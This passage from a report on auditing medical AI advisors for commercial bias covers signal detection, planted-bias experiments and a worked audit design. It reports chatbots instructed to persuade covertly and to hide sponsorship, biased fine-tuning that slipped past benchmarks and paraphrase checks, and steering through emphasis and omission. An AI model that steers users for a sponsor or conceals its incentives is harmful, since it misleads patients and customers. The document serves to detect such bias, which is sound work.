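### Poor discrimination or a lean towards care

Suppose an auditor tests two advisors only on patients who do not need an MRI, and both recommend one 30% of the time. The auditor then adds matching patients who do need the scan. The first advisor recommends it to 70% of them and the second to 99%. The first advisor is poor at telling the two groups apart and makes the wrong recommendation for 30% of each. The second tells them apart much better but leans heavily towards scanning. A developer would have to improve the first advisor's medical reasoning but might only need to give the second a different instruction.

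Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, quantifies this distinction. It assumes that the advisor scores each patient description by how much the patient seems to need the service. It also assumes that the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who need the service and one for patients who do not, with the first centred on a higher score. The advisor recommends the service whenever the score passes a cut-off.

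The hit rate is the share of patients needing the service to whom the advisor recommends it. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients not needing it to whom the advisor recommends it anyway. From these two rates, an auditor can calculate

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The second, the criterion *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means the advisor leans towards recommending. The first advisor in the example has a d′ of 1.05 and a criterion of 0, and the second has a d′ of 2.85 and a criterion of −0.90.

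Before using the study's percentages, an auditor has to know what they are percentages of. "In 0.6% of cases" could mean 0.6% of all answers or 0.6% of answers about patients who needed care. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) settles the point in its account of the study. The models wrongly advised against care in 0.6% of the cases that required it, and wrongly recommended care in 5.4% of the cases that did not. The hit rate is therefore 0.994 and the false-alarm rate 0.054:

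z(0.994) = 2.51 and z(0.054) = −1.61

d′ = 2.51 + 1.61 = 4.12

c = −½ × (2.51 − 1.61) = −0.45

Under the other reading, in which half of the scenarios required care, the miss rate would be 1.2%, d′ would fall to about 3.9, and the criterion would be closer to neutral, at about −0.3.

A d′ of 4.1 is very high. With a neutral cut-off, an advisor with that score would make each kind of error only about 2% of the time. The criterion of −0.45 indicates a moderate lean towards care, which can be reasonable. If equal numbers of patients did and did not need the service, this cut-off would suit someone who considered a missed necessary service about six times as bad as an unnecessary one. Most doctors would probably accept that ratio for a suspected spinal tumour, but perhaps not for a thyroid nodule.

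The lean may also be confined to a few topics. If the 13 less disputed topics have a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% and the same hit rate as the whole set, their criterion is −0.04, almost exactly neutral. The pooled figure of −0.45 would then describe hardly any individual topics. Pooling the six models hides differences in the same way, so an auditor should calculate both quantities for each model and, where there are enough answers, for each service.

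As with the claims measures, a low false-alarm rate can still produce many errors. If 50 of 1,000 people who ask about a test need it, an advisor with the study's rates would recommend it to about 50 who need it and 51 who do not.

### What steering would change

A financial interest gives an advisor no new information about the patient. It should therefore leave d′ unchanged and lower the criterion, so that the advisor recommends services on weaker evidence of need, as in the economists' model of caesareans.

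The next table starts with the study's results and changes them in two ways. The second row moves the criterion half a standard deviation towards recommending. The third keeps the original criterion but worsens discrimination.

| | Needed care recommended | Unneeded care recommended | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study's results | 99.4% | 5.4% | 4.1 | −0.45 |
| Stronger lean | 99.9% | 13.4% | 4.1 | −0.95 |
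| Weaker discrimination | 97.8% | 13.4% | 3.1 | −0.45 |

The advisors in the last two rows recommend unneeded care equally often, so an auditor who tested only patients who don't need care could not tell them apart. Among patients who need care, the advisor with the stronger lean would miss about 1 in 1,000, and the one with weaker discrimination would miss about 22 in 1,000.

Distinguishing 1 miss from 22 takes many answers. With 100 patients who need care, the auditor would expect about two misses from the weaker advisor and would have an 11% chance of seeing none. The calculated values are also unstable when misses are this rare. If the 0.6% came from six misses in 1,000 answers, three more misses would have reduced d′ from 4.1 to 4.0, and three fewer would have raised it to 4.4. An auditor could get steadier estimates by writing harder pairs, in which the justifying fact is easier to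 overlook.

A shift in the criterion is consistent with steering, but it would look the same if a developer had made the model more cautious after a missed diagnosis. Paired scenarios measure the lean toward recommending more services, and an incentive contrast is needed to find out whether money causes it. Combining the two methods is stronger than using either alone, because if the criterion shifts but d′ stays the same when the advisor's owner also owns the scanner, the auditor can rule out that the extra sentence about ownership merely confused the model.

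Some kinds of steering would also reduce d′. An owner could instruct the advisor to recommend a scan to everyone with back pain, whatever their history. The advisor would then give the same answer to both scenarios in every back-pain pair, and d′ for that service would fall to zero. A fall in d′ therefore doesn't prove that the error was unintentional. The test would also miss an advisor that steers by asking leading questions, because the scenarios already contain all the facts.

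According to ynet, the study did not test how the models respond to a patient who insists. Ariel told the site that models have become much better at standing firm when they recognise a potential danger, but people can still persuade them in the end. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency visits in which patients pressed for care, found that models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. It suggests that the dangers of opioids are vivid and immediate, whereas the harms of an unnecessary scan are delayed and spread out. Its models date from January 2026 or earlier and its cases were different, so the 44% is not directly comparable with the 5.4%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that answers to calm, complete descriptions may understate how much unneeded imaging an advisor would recommend in practice. An owner could also bias an advisor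 by making it quicker to agree when patients ask for services the owner sells. Scenarios without pressure would not reveal this.

### Restraint on the list, excess elsewhere

*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises the other October study, in which AI plans cost 3.2 times as much as the doctors' ($314 a visit against $97). Both results can be true because the two studies gave the models different tasks.

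Each Choosing Wisely scenario tests one doubtful service, whereas an open-ended care plan gives an advisor many chances to recommend unnecessary ones. Suppose a plan could plausibly include 40 services that the patient does not need. If an advisor recommended each of them 5.4% of the time, the average plan would contain about two unnecessary services. The advisor would therefore seem to recommend much more unnecessary care in the care-plan study than in the scenario study, even if it recommended every such service at the same rate.

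It probably does not treat every service alike. The services the campaign advises against are among the most widely discussed examples of overuse, and the arguments against them will appear many times in the medical literature used to train a model. No comparable campaign has targeted much of what filled the AI care plans, such as one more thyroid test for a tired patient or a referral that a doctor would not have made. Ariel's remark about learning doctors' habits applies here too. The models may have learned to hold back on services whose overuse doctors have written about, and to follow ordinary practice on the rest.

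The study's 15 recommendations are also only 2% to 3% of the campaign's total. Health Net Federal Services' *History of Choosing Wisely* counts over 500 recommendations on as many as 120 topics, and the ABIM Foundation counts more than 700. Specialty societies chose tests and procedures common in their own fields and had little reason to list appointments with their own members, but referrals accounted for about half of the excess in the cost study. Health Net Federal Services adds that the recommendations are meant to start a conversation and should not determine what an insurer covers, so using them to mark answers right or wrong stretches their purpose.

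The studies also used different standards. The Israeli team compared each answer with a written recommendation, while the cost study compared each plan with what the treating doctor had done. A blood test that no guideline forbids and that the doctor did not order counts as excess in the cost study but would not appear in the Israeli study.

An audit based on a list can therefore pass an advisor that recommends too many services that aren't on the list. If the woman with back pain asks a hospital's chatbot whether she needs an MRI, it may correctly tell her that she does not, which would earn full marks on a Choosing Wisely test. But if she asks what she should do about her back, it may suggest a blood count, a vitamin D test, a visit to the hospital's spine clinic and a check-up in two weeks. These services would bring the hospital business, and she does not need all of them, but the test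 would miss the problem because it doesn't include open-ended questions like hers.

### Better scores on published recommendations

Models are getting better quickly at matching published advice. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations on the US Preventive Services Task Force's website in May 2025. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a question from a person it applied to, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked, asking whether to be screened for a swollen abdominal artery. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the official advice.

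The researchers tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three models tested in both years. Answers matched the advice 55.1% of the time in 2025 and 67.7% in 2026. The best score rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. The three models tested twice scored about the same each time, so the gain came from newer models, not an easier test.

The Task Force gives each service a grade, and the results differ widely between grades.

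| Grade | Official advice | Recommendations | Matched, 2025 | Matched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recommends (substantial benefit) | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B | Recommends (moderate benefit) | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C | Offer selectively | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D | Recommends against | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I | Evidence insufficient | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Grade D is the closest to low-value care, and the models improved more on it than on any other grade. They still matched grade A more often than grade D, but this does not necessarily show a lean towards recommending. The two grades cover different services, so they are not pairs, and an answer may fail to match grade D because it avoids taking a position, not because it recommends the service.

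A language model sorted the answers into four categories and classed 98% of the 2025 answers and 84.7% of the 2026 answers as equivocating or as encouraging the user to seek more information. Johnson and Gaissmaier think this explains the high scores for grade C, where the official advice is to rely on professional judgement and the patient's preferences. A model that advises every user to weigh the options with a doctor will be right about grade C, even if it has no information about the service.

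The judging model often rated an answer a match when it had two rating options, but equivocal when it had four. One reply to a pregnant woman listed the benefits of breastfeeding counselling, called the decision personal and advised her to talk to her healthcare provider. This counted as a match with the Task Force's recommendation of the counselling. The judging model's ratings were very similar when it repeated them, which shows that they were consistent but not that they were accurate.

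The models could often identify the official advice even when they did not state it plainly. When the researchers asked for a letter grade, which left no room to hedge, the 2026 models were right 79.7% of the time, and the two best were right 94.4% of the time. Removing the phrase "non-binding, hypothetical advice" from the standard question reduced the share of equivocal answers from 84.7% to 50.8%. It also lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 87.8% to 80.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 81.3% to 87.8%, putting GPT-5.5 ahead.

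### Counting hedged answers

An auditor looking for steering has to decide whether "an MRI may be worth discussing with your doctor" is a recommendation. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of AI advice on mental health, explicitly counts a treatment as recommended even if the answer says to use it only if a doctor agrees or something else fails. It treats merely naming a treatment as neutral, and it does not count listing a treatment's risks as advising against it.

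The choice of rule can hide steering completely. Suppose an advisor gives the following answers about MRI scans, first with no financial interest and then with one.

| Answers about 100 patients | Recommends | Hedges | Advises against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need the scan | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| Do not need it, no interest | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Do not need it, with interest | 5 | 35 | 60 |

If only plain recommendations count, the false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases and the auditor finds nothing. If hedged answers also count, the rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Counting them also moves the criterion for the advisor without a financial interest from −0.12 to −0.74, although its answers are identical. That shift is larger than the one used to represent a stronger lean in the earlier table. Two auditors who treat hedges differently could therefore report very different leans for the same model, so an auditor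 should fix the rule in advance and publish the three categories separately.

Johnson and Gaissmaier point out that hedging may be appropriate for a system that is not a doctor, and call for research on whether hedged answers lead people to seek more information. If a chatbot books patients with its owner's doctors, a suggestion to discuss an MRI can lead to a paid visit even if the doctor decides against the scan.

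## Experiments that plant a commercial bias in an AI advisor

An auditor might find that a hospital's advisor suggests discussing an MRI more often when the hospital owns the scanner, but still not know how often such findings correctly identify a biased advisor. Measuring that requires testing advisors already known to have a commercial bias, and companies don't disclose such bias. Practice Fusion's motive, for example, became public only through a criminal case.

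Researchers can know what bias an AI advisor has by planting it themselves, just as they know an undercover patient's condition in advance. They instruct or train an ordinary model to favour something, then see what a test detects.

This makes it possible to score a detection method. An auditor could prepare 40 copies of an advisor, have a colleague plant a bias in 20 of them, and test all 40 without knowing which are biased. If the method flags 18 of the biased copies and 3 of the others, its detection rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 15%. The colleague can then weaken the bias step by step to find the smallest one the method still detects. The experiments so far mostly involve shopping and were mainly meant to measure how far models comply with a sponsor, but we can learn a good deal from them about which tests would work.

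### Books with a hidden sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments run at Princeton University in early 2026. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without telling most participants, the researchers had a program pick a fifth of the displayed books at random and treat them as sponsored.

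| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

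The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. With the chatbot that hid its purpose, 14.6% of participants noticed some bias, and those who did usually named the right books. The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

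User complaints would therefore be a poor way to find a steered advisor. The steering is easy to detect in participants' choices, though, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random. Sponsored books were on average no better, cheaper or closer to the reader's taste than the others, so people who weren't steered would have chosen one about 20% of the time. The chatbot that hid its purpose doubled that rate. With 403 participants, the gap of 20.7 points is about ten times the standard error. By a standard calculation, about 35 participants would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

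An auditor of a real advisor cannot assign which option is sponsored. A hospital makes money from MRI scans but not from walking, and the two also differ in medical merit, so a preference for scans could reflect either. The closest substitute is to randomise who owns the scanner and compare the advisor's recommendations.

### Flights, commissions and a faulty test

An earlier study, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), planted a conflict of interest that was easier to judge. It had 23 models act as travel-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines that paid the booking site. The researchers drew these airlines at random for each trial. The assistant then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other.

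Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. But Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so an audit that only checked facts would have passed every model.

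Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on twelve models, ten of them open-weight models that anyone can download. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but that figure depends on which model classifies the replies. The researchers had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies, and the models counted 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight.

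A programming error did more damage. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that classified the replies reached its length limit before giving a classification, and the program recorded the reply as unclear. The measured sponsored rate was 4.7%. They traced the error because this result disagreed with published figures. An auditor of a new medical product would have no published figures for comparison and might have cleared a heavily biased advisor. Running the same test on a copy of the advisor with a planted bias would expose such an error, much as a laboratory checks a blood test on a known positive sample.

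The flight experiments also suggest how to set up an incentive contrast. Maier and colleagues varied the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% of the fare with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. This changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Doctors respond to the size of a fee, but this model responded mainly to the instruction about whom to favour and to the customer's wealth. An auditor who only varied how much a hospital earns from a scan could miss steering that a plain instruction causes. The auditor also has to keep the patient's apparent wealth the same within each comparison. Across the 23 models in the original study, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time and poorer ones 48.6%. The Swiss dentists showed the opposite pattern, recommending more fillings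 to the man in cheap clothes.

### Asking again in other words

Maier and colleagues then tested what a customer could do about the steering. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and changed nothing else. The table shows the averages for the ten open models.

| Request added to the message | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
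| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The last request combines a comparison table with an instruction to choose by price. That instruction alone brought the rate down to 2.4%, and the researchers did not test the table without it, so it is unclear whether an auditor could detect a steered advisor by asking for a comparison and seeing whether the answer changes. A patient who asks for the cheapest acceptable option is also asking a different medical question, and an honest advisor may well give a different answer.

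In a fairer test, the auditor would ask the advisor to describe the benefits and risks of every option, including waiting, before it makes a recommendation. The auditor would still need to know how often unbiased advisors change their answers. Maier and colleagues tried their requests only on models that had the sponsorship instruction, so they measured how often the method detects a biased model but not how often it wrongly flags an unbiased one. That false-positive rate may be high in medicine, since harmless rewording lowered every model's score in the NOHARM benchmark.

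The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In 1,000 pairs of answers with and without the request for a table, 465 changed from the sponsored flight to something else, and only 6 changed the other way. Random instability would produce roughly equal numbers. If rewording a question about back pain changed 40 answers in 1,000, and 38 of them moved away from the owner's scanner, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. Over-caution could still be the cause, because writing down the case for waiting may also change an over-cautious model's answer. The auditor should therefore run the same check on services the owner does not sell.

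Rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes can miss a biased advisor. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted harmful biases in medical advice, either through hidden instructions or through further training, and then had a model paraphrase the inputs. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of answers altered by the bias fell by an average of 33 percentage points for hidden instructions and 43 for further training. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by only 6 and 17 points. When the biased training itself included paraphrased inputs, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama. A company that trained its advisor on varied questions, as a sensible developer would, might therefore defeat the test unintentionally.

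### Emphasis and omission

The chatbots in the book experiment often promoted sponsored books through emphasis, which is harder to see than a changed recommendation. Salvi and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. These chatbots were also 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or dampening remarks to an unsponsored book. They rarely made things up outright.

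The AI advisor used superlatives for almost every sponsored book, but they did not predict which books people chose. The strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and brief, flat descriptions of them. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal.

Suppose the woman with ten days of back pain asks two advisors what her options are. The first tells her that most pain like hers settles within weeks, that gentle exercise helps, and that an MRI at this stage usually shows harmless wear. The second tells her that an MRI would show her discs and nerves in detail, that some people prefer to wait, and that results from exercise vary. Both mention waiting, exercise and an MRI without recommending any of them, so a count of recommended services would give them the same score.

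Differences this small can affect what patients do. In *Subtle Differences in Physician Communication and Substantial Impacts on Patient Decision‐Making*, Park, Lee and Do (2025) asked 1,229 South Korean adults to imagine going to an emergency department after a minor head injury. The examination was normal, so a CT scan would have been low-value care. The doctor told a random half that they could have a scan to confirm more precisely that nothing was wrong, and 68.5% of them were willing to have it. The doctor recommended the scan to the other half, and 76.6% were willing.

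The doctor then told the willing participants about the radiation, the slightly higher risk of a brain tumour and the minimal benefit. More than half of them changed their minds, which cut the share still willing in the group without a recommendation from 68.5% to about 31%. Omitting this information thus raised willingness by about 37 percentage points, compared with 8 for an explicit recommendation. Participants who had declined after hearing the risks then learned that the doctor would not be liable for anything missed without a scan, and about 69% of them switched back.

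The 37-point figure is less reliable than the 8-point one. Everyone who was willing heard about the risks, so there was no comparison group, and people who are asked the same question again may guess that the researchers expect a new answer. By the end of the sequence, the gap between the two randomly assigned groups had narrowed to 5.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. The injuries were also imagined. Still, an advisor could plausibly sell many needless scans without ever recommending one, by not mentioning the radiation.

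An auditor could measure emphasis by recording each option's position, the number of words about it, and whether the advisor mentions its risks. In the book experiment, these signals weakened when the chatbot hid its purpose, but sponsored books still got 29 more words, and the gap in caveats was still 38 points. Measuring wording alone is not enough, because the chatbot that changed only the order, showing sponsored books first, described all the books alike, yet its users chose sponsored ones significantly more often than chance would predict.

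Uneven emphasis does not prove that anyone paid for it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied a chatbot that patients at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, could use before an appointment. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, but it usually added a warning when it discussed medication. This matches the pattern of the persuading bookseller, with tests in place of sponsored books, but the researchers had planted no sponsor. They attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while a needless test costs the developer nothing. *Curbside Chatbots* found that models emphasised brands, also without a planted sponsor. The models were far more likely to add a psychiatric drug's brand name when talking to patients or caregivers than to clinicians,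 and for one drug they often gave the brand name alone.

An incentive contrast should therefore compare the emphasis on each option as well as the recommendations.

### A planted push towards unneeded tests

Yang and colleagues ran one of the few planted-bias experiments on medical advice. Using notes from real hospital patients, they made models recommend unnecessary scans, among other harms. The table shows how often GPT-4o recommended each test for about 200 patients.

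| Version of GPT-4o | Ultrasound | CT | X-ray | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43% | 64% | 60% | 30% |
| With a biased hidden instruction | 94% | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Further trained on ordinary answers | 50% | 75% | 72% | 46% |
| Further trained on biased answers | 97% | 92% | 98% | 97% |

Some checks on the medical model failed to detect the bias. The version trained on biased answers scored 81.5% on medical exam questions, against 80.2% for the version trained on ordinary answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of advertising in chatbots, similarly found that adding adverts lowered a model's scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell the altered answers from the clean ones. Its accuracy was below 1%, which presumably means it classified nearly all the altered answers as clean.

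Comparing different models would not have worked reliably either. GPT-4 with the biased instruction recommended an X-ray for 63% of the patients, and GPT-4o without any bias did so for 60%.

The third row shows a problem with comparing an advisor to the underlying model before the company adapted it, a method that otherwise looks promising. Further training on ordinary, unbiased answers raised GPT-4o's MRI recommendations from 30% to 46%. The same kind of training lowered GPT-4's slightly, from 25% to 22%. A hospital that adapted GPT-4o in good faith could therefore appear to have biased it toward recommending MRI scans. The auditor needs a second adapted copy, trained the same way on material with no commercial slant, and few companies would have a reason to make one.

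This experiment doesn't closely resemble realistic steering. The bias was crude, the models are now old, and no owner stood to gain. A hospital that recommended an MRI to 94% of its patients would also soon attract attention. However, needless recommendations rose with the share of biased examples in the training data, so researchers could train a model with a fainter bias. The Mount Sinai experiment with labelled drug adverts was subtler and planted a real commercial interest, but it concerned the choice between drugs. Nobody appears to have published the experiment auditors would most like to see, in which researchers secretly give a medical advisor a weak bias toward a service its owner profits from, and other people try to detect it.

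### From shopping to medicine

Crossman, Weng and colleagues warn in *Advertising and large language models* (2026) that, through language models, advertising could influence patients' choice of clinicians, investigations and treatments. The shopping experiments make this plausible for some of those choices but provide less evidence about the others.

Each shopper got one book and each traveller needed one flight, so steering changed which product they chose but could not change how many. The medical equivalent is sending a patient for an MRI at a hospital belonging to the advisor's owner instead of at another hospital. Steering towards more services means persuading someone to have a scan they would not otherwise have had. The book experiment came closest to testing this at the end, when participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with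 no significant difference between groups, so the persuasion changed which book people chose without making them noticeably keener to own one.

A smaller part of the flight study resembles overuse more closely. Wu and colleagues had models help with maths problems that the models could easily solve, and told them to promote paid study services when the user needed one. All the models tried to solve the problem, but many then recommended a service anyway. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of answers, and GPT-5.1 never did. In the repeat study, the ten open models averaged 68%. An auditor also can't assume that models will refuse to promote a harmful product. When a user in financial trouble asked for advice, nine of the ten models in the original test promoted a sponsored payday lender at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

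Patients may be easier to steer than shoppers, because they know less about MRI scans than readers know about novels, but a doctor usually has to agree to the scan. The Sichuan hospital provides the best evidence on how much a chatbot can still influence testing when a doctor must agree, because Chen and colleagues randomly offered the chatbot to half of the patients who had booked with certain doctors, then followed 11,666 visits. The offer raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, and the researchers estimate that the increase among users was 16 points. The increase occurred mainly with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

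The chatbot's warnings about medication also lowered the prescription rate by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. The savings on drugs offset the extra spending on tests, so an auditor who tracked the hospital's total spending per visit would have found no change.

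## A worked audit of a medical AI advisor

In this invented example, a hospital group that owns imaging centres, a laboratory and several specialist clinics gives its patients an AI advisor. An insurer that covers many of these patients hires an auditor to find out whether the advisor steers them towards the group's services. All figures for the group and its advisor are illustrative.

Nobody appears to have published such an audit of a medical advisor. The nearest equivalent for AI concerns billing. Companies that sell access to language models often charge by the length of the answer, so they can earn more by padding it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes how an outsider can test for this. The auditor asks each question twice, once with an added probe that lengthens the answer, and compares the two lengths, since padded answers grow less. The researchers also tried harmless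 changes to the seller's instructions, to check that these did not cause false alarms. A medical audit can use both the paired comparison and the harmless changes.

### Writing the scenarios

The auditor chooses 20 services, 15 that earn the group money and five that don't, such as a free exercise programme. Only about half of the 20 appear on published lists of low-value care. The rest are services such as thyroid tests for tired patients, specialist referrals and check-ups two weeks later. Services like these made up much of the excess in the study of AI care plans.

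For each service, the auditor writes 15 scenarios in which the patient does not need it, and pairs each with a matching version that adds a fact justifying the service. Another 15 scenarios describe uncertain cases, which a panel of doctors has rated in the middle of the appropriateness scale. In a further 350 scenarios, the auditor asks an open question, such as what the woman with ten days of back pain should do.

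Software can do much of the work of writing the cases. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, into 3,200 scenarios. For treatment scenarios, the models first converted each article into a decision tree that branches on facts such as severity and other illnesses. Two neighbouring branches could supply a pair of cases. However, a reference work mostly sets out what doctors should do, so the auditor would have to add many of the cases where the right answer is to do nothing. Doctors should check all the cases, including those written by software.

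The person asking has to stay the same within each comparison. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians about the same cases. The patient should also be equally insistent each time, because the models in *SycoEval-EM* often gave in to people who pressed for a CT scan.

### Changing only the financial interest

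The best model for this step is Lu's (2014) undercover study, *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, which varied where patients would buy their drugs. Two testers posed as relatives of an absent patient. One invented patient had slightly raised blood fats that did not require a drug under medical guidelines. When doctors could profit from the sale, they prescribed unneeded drugs to 64% of insured patients and 40% of uninsured ones.

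Currie and colleagues used the same contrast in their antibiotic study. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, the share of patients with a viral sore throat who received an antibiotic fell from 85% to 14% when the patients said they would use an outside pharmacy.

Lu's script has two details worth copying. All the patients lived in another region, which gave them a natural reason to buy their drugs elsewhere. The testers volunteered only the test results and gave scripted answers to other questions. An auditor can run some scenarios as conversations in the same way to see whether the advisor looks for reasons to recommend a scan.

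In the main comparison, the woman with back pain says that the imaging centre she would use belongs either to the hospital group or to a competitor. The two centres have the same price, waiting time and distance from her home. A second comparison changes how the group is paid. In one version her insurer pays the group for each scan, and in the other it pays the group a fixed sum per patient each year, so each scan costs the group money. Her own share of the bill stays the same.

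A third comparison tests the advisor before and after a change in the group's business. If the group bought a sleep clinic in June, the auditor can give the same cases to the May and July versions of the advisor and see whether the July version sends more people for sleep tests. This comparison can detect a bias that the group has built into every answer, which the other two comparisons would miss.

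The auditor also runs the 300 unneeded-care scenarios with an irrelevant sentence added, such as "The imaging centre has a new telephone number." The auditor sends all the versions to the advisor in random order over the same few weeks.

| Scenarios | Number | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Service not needed | 300 | 6,000 |
| Service needed | 300 | 6,000 |
| Uncertain | 300 | 6,000 |
| Open question | 350 | 7,000 |
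| Not needed, with an irrelevant sentence | the same 300 | 3,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 28,000 |

These figures allow for ten answers to each scenario under each of the two ownership conditions. The other comparisons would need additional answers. The number of answers is large but practical, since *Curbside Chatbots* analysed 35,055.

### Scoring the answers blind

Scorers classify each answer as recommending the service, hedging, or advising against it. They also use a single price list to price every order in the open-ended plans, and record how many words each answer gives to each option and whether it mentions that option's risks. Scorers should not know which condition an answer came from, so a program first replaces the names of clinics and owners with neutral labels. To check the blinding, the scorers guess the condition for a sample of answers at the end, and the blinding has failed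 if they do better than chance.

A language model can do most of the scoring, but it must be given only the text the patient would see. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking experiment, their scoring model in an early run was also given the booking assistant's private reasoning, which contained the heading "Sponsoring Partners" from the assistant's instructions. The scoring model counted this as disclosure to the customer. The measured concealment rate was 3%, whereas the original study had found about 96%.

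The auditor has to name one main result in advance. In this audit, that result is the share of answers that plainly recommend a service the patient does not need. Other measures can support the main result but cannot replace it if that share is zero.

### Versions with a known answer

The audit then runs the same scenarios on two other versions of the advisor. One has the same underlying model and medical instructions but no connection to the group. The other is a copy of that version in which a colleague has planted a small bias towards the group's services. If the audit finds steering in the unbiased version, or misses it in the biased copy, the audit is faulty. Testing all three versions takes 84,000 answers.

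Testing one biased and one unbiased copy of the advisor can reveal a gross error in the audit, but not how often the audit goes wrong. To estimate its error rates, the auditor needs many copies of each kind, each with differently worded instructions. Even if 20 unbiased copies produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. With 60 copies and no false alarms, the upper limit falls to about 5%. If the audit catches 18 of 20 planted biases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

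### How many answers, and how many patients

Suppose the advisor recommends unneeded services in 5.4% of answers when a competitor would provide them, which is the rate in the Israeli study, and in 7.4% when its owner would. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The 1.96 means an unbiased advisor would fail the test 5% of the time, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 2,340 answers per condition. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of answers needed.

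The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one scenario are not. An advisor that recommends an MRI to the woman with back pain once will probably recommend it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. On one reading test in which many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

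*GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for the size of the problem. Repeated answers inflate the number needed by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where *m* is the number of answers per scenario and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose *ρ* is 0.5. With ten answers per scenario, the factor is 5.5, and the auditor needs about 12,900 answers per condition instead of 2,340. If the auditor asked about one patient 2,340 times, the answers would be worth about as much as two independent ones.

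Using the same scenarios in both conditions recovers most of this loss. A patient who tends to get a scan recommended will do so in both, and the tendency cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. What remains is chance variation, which more answers reduce, and real differences in how much steering affects each scenario, which only more scenarios can average out:

scenarios needed = 7.84 × (v + w ÷ m) ÷ 0.02²

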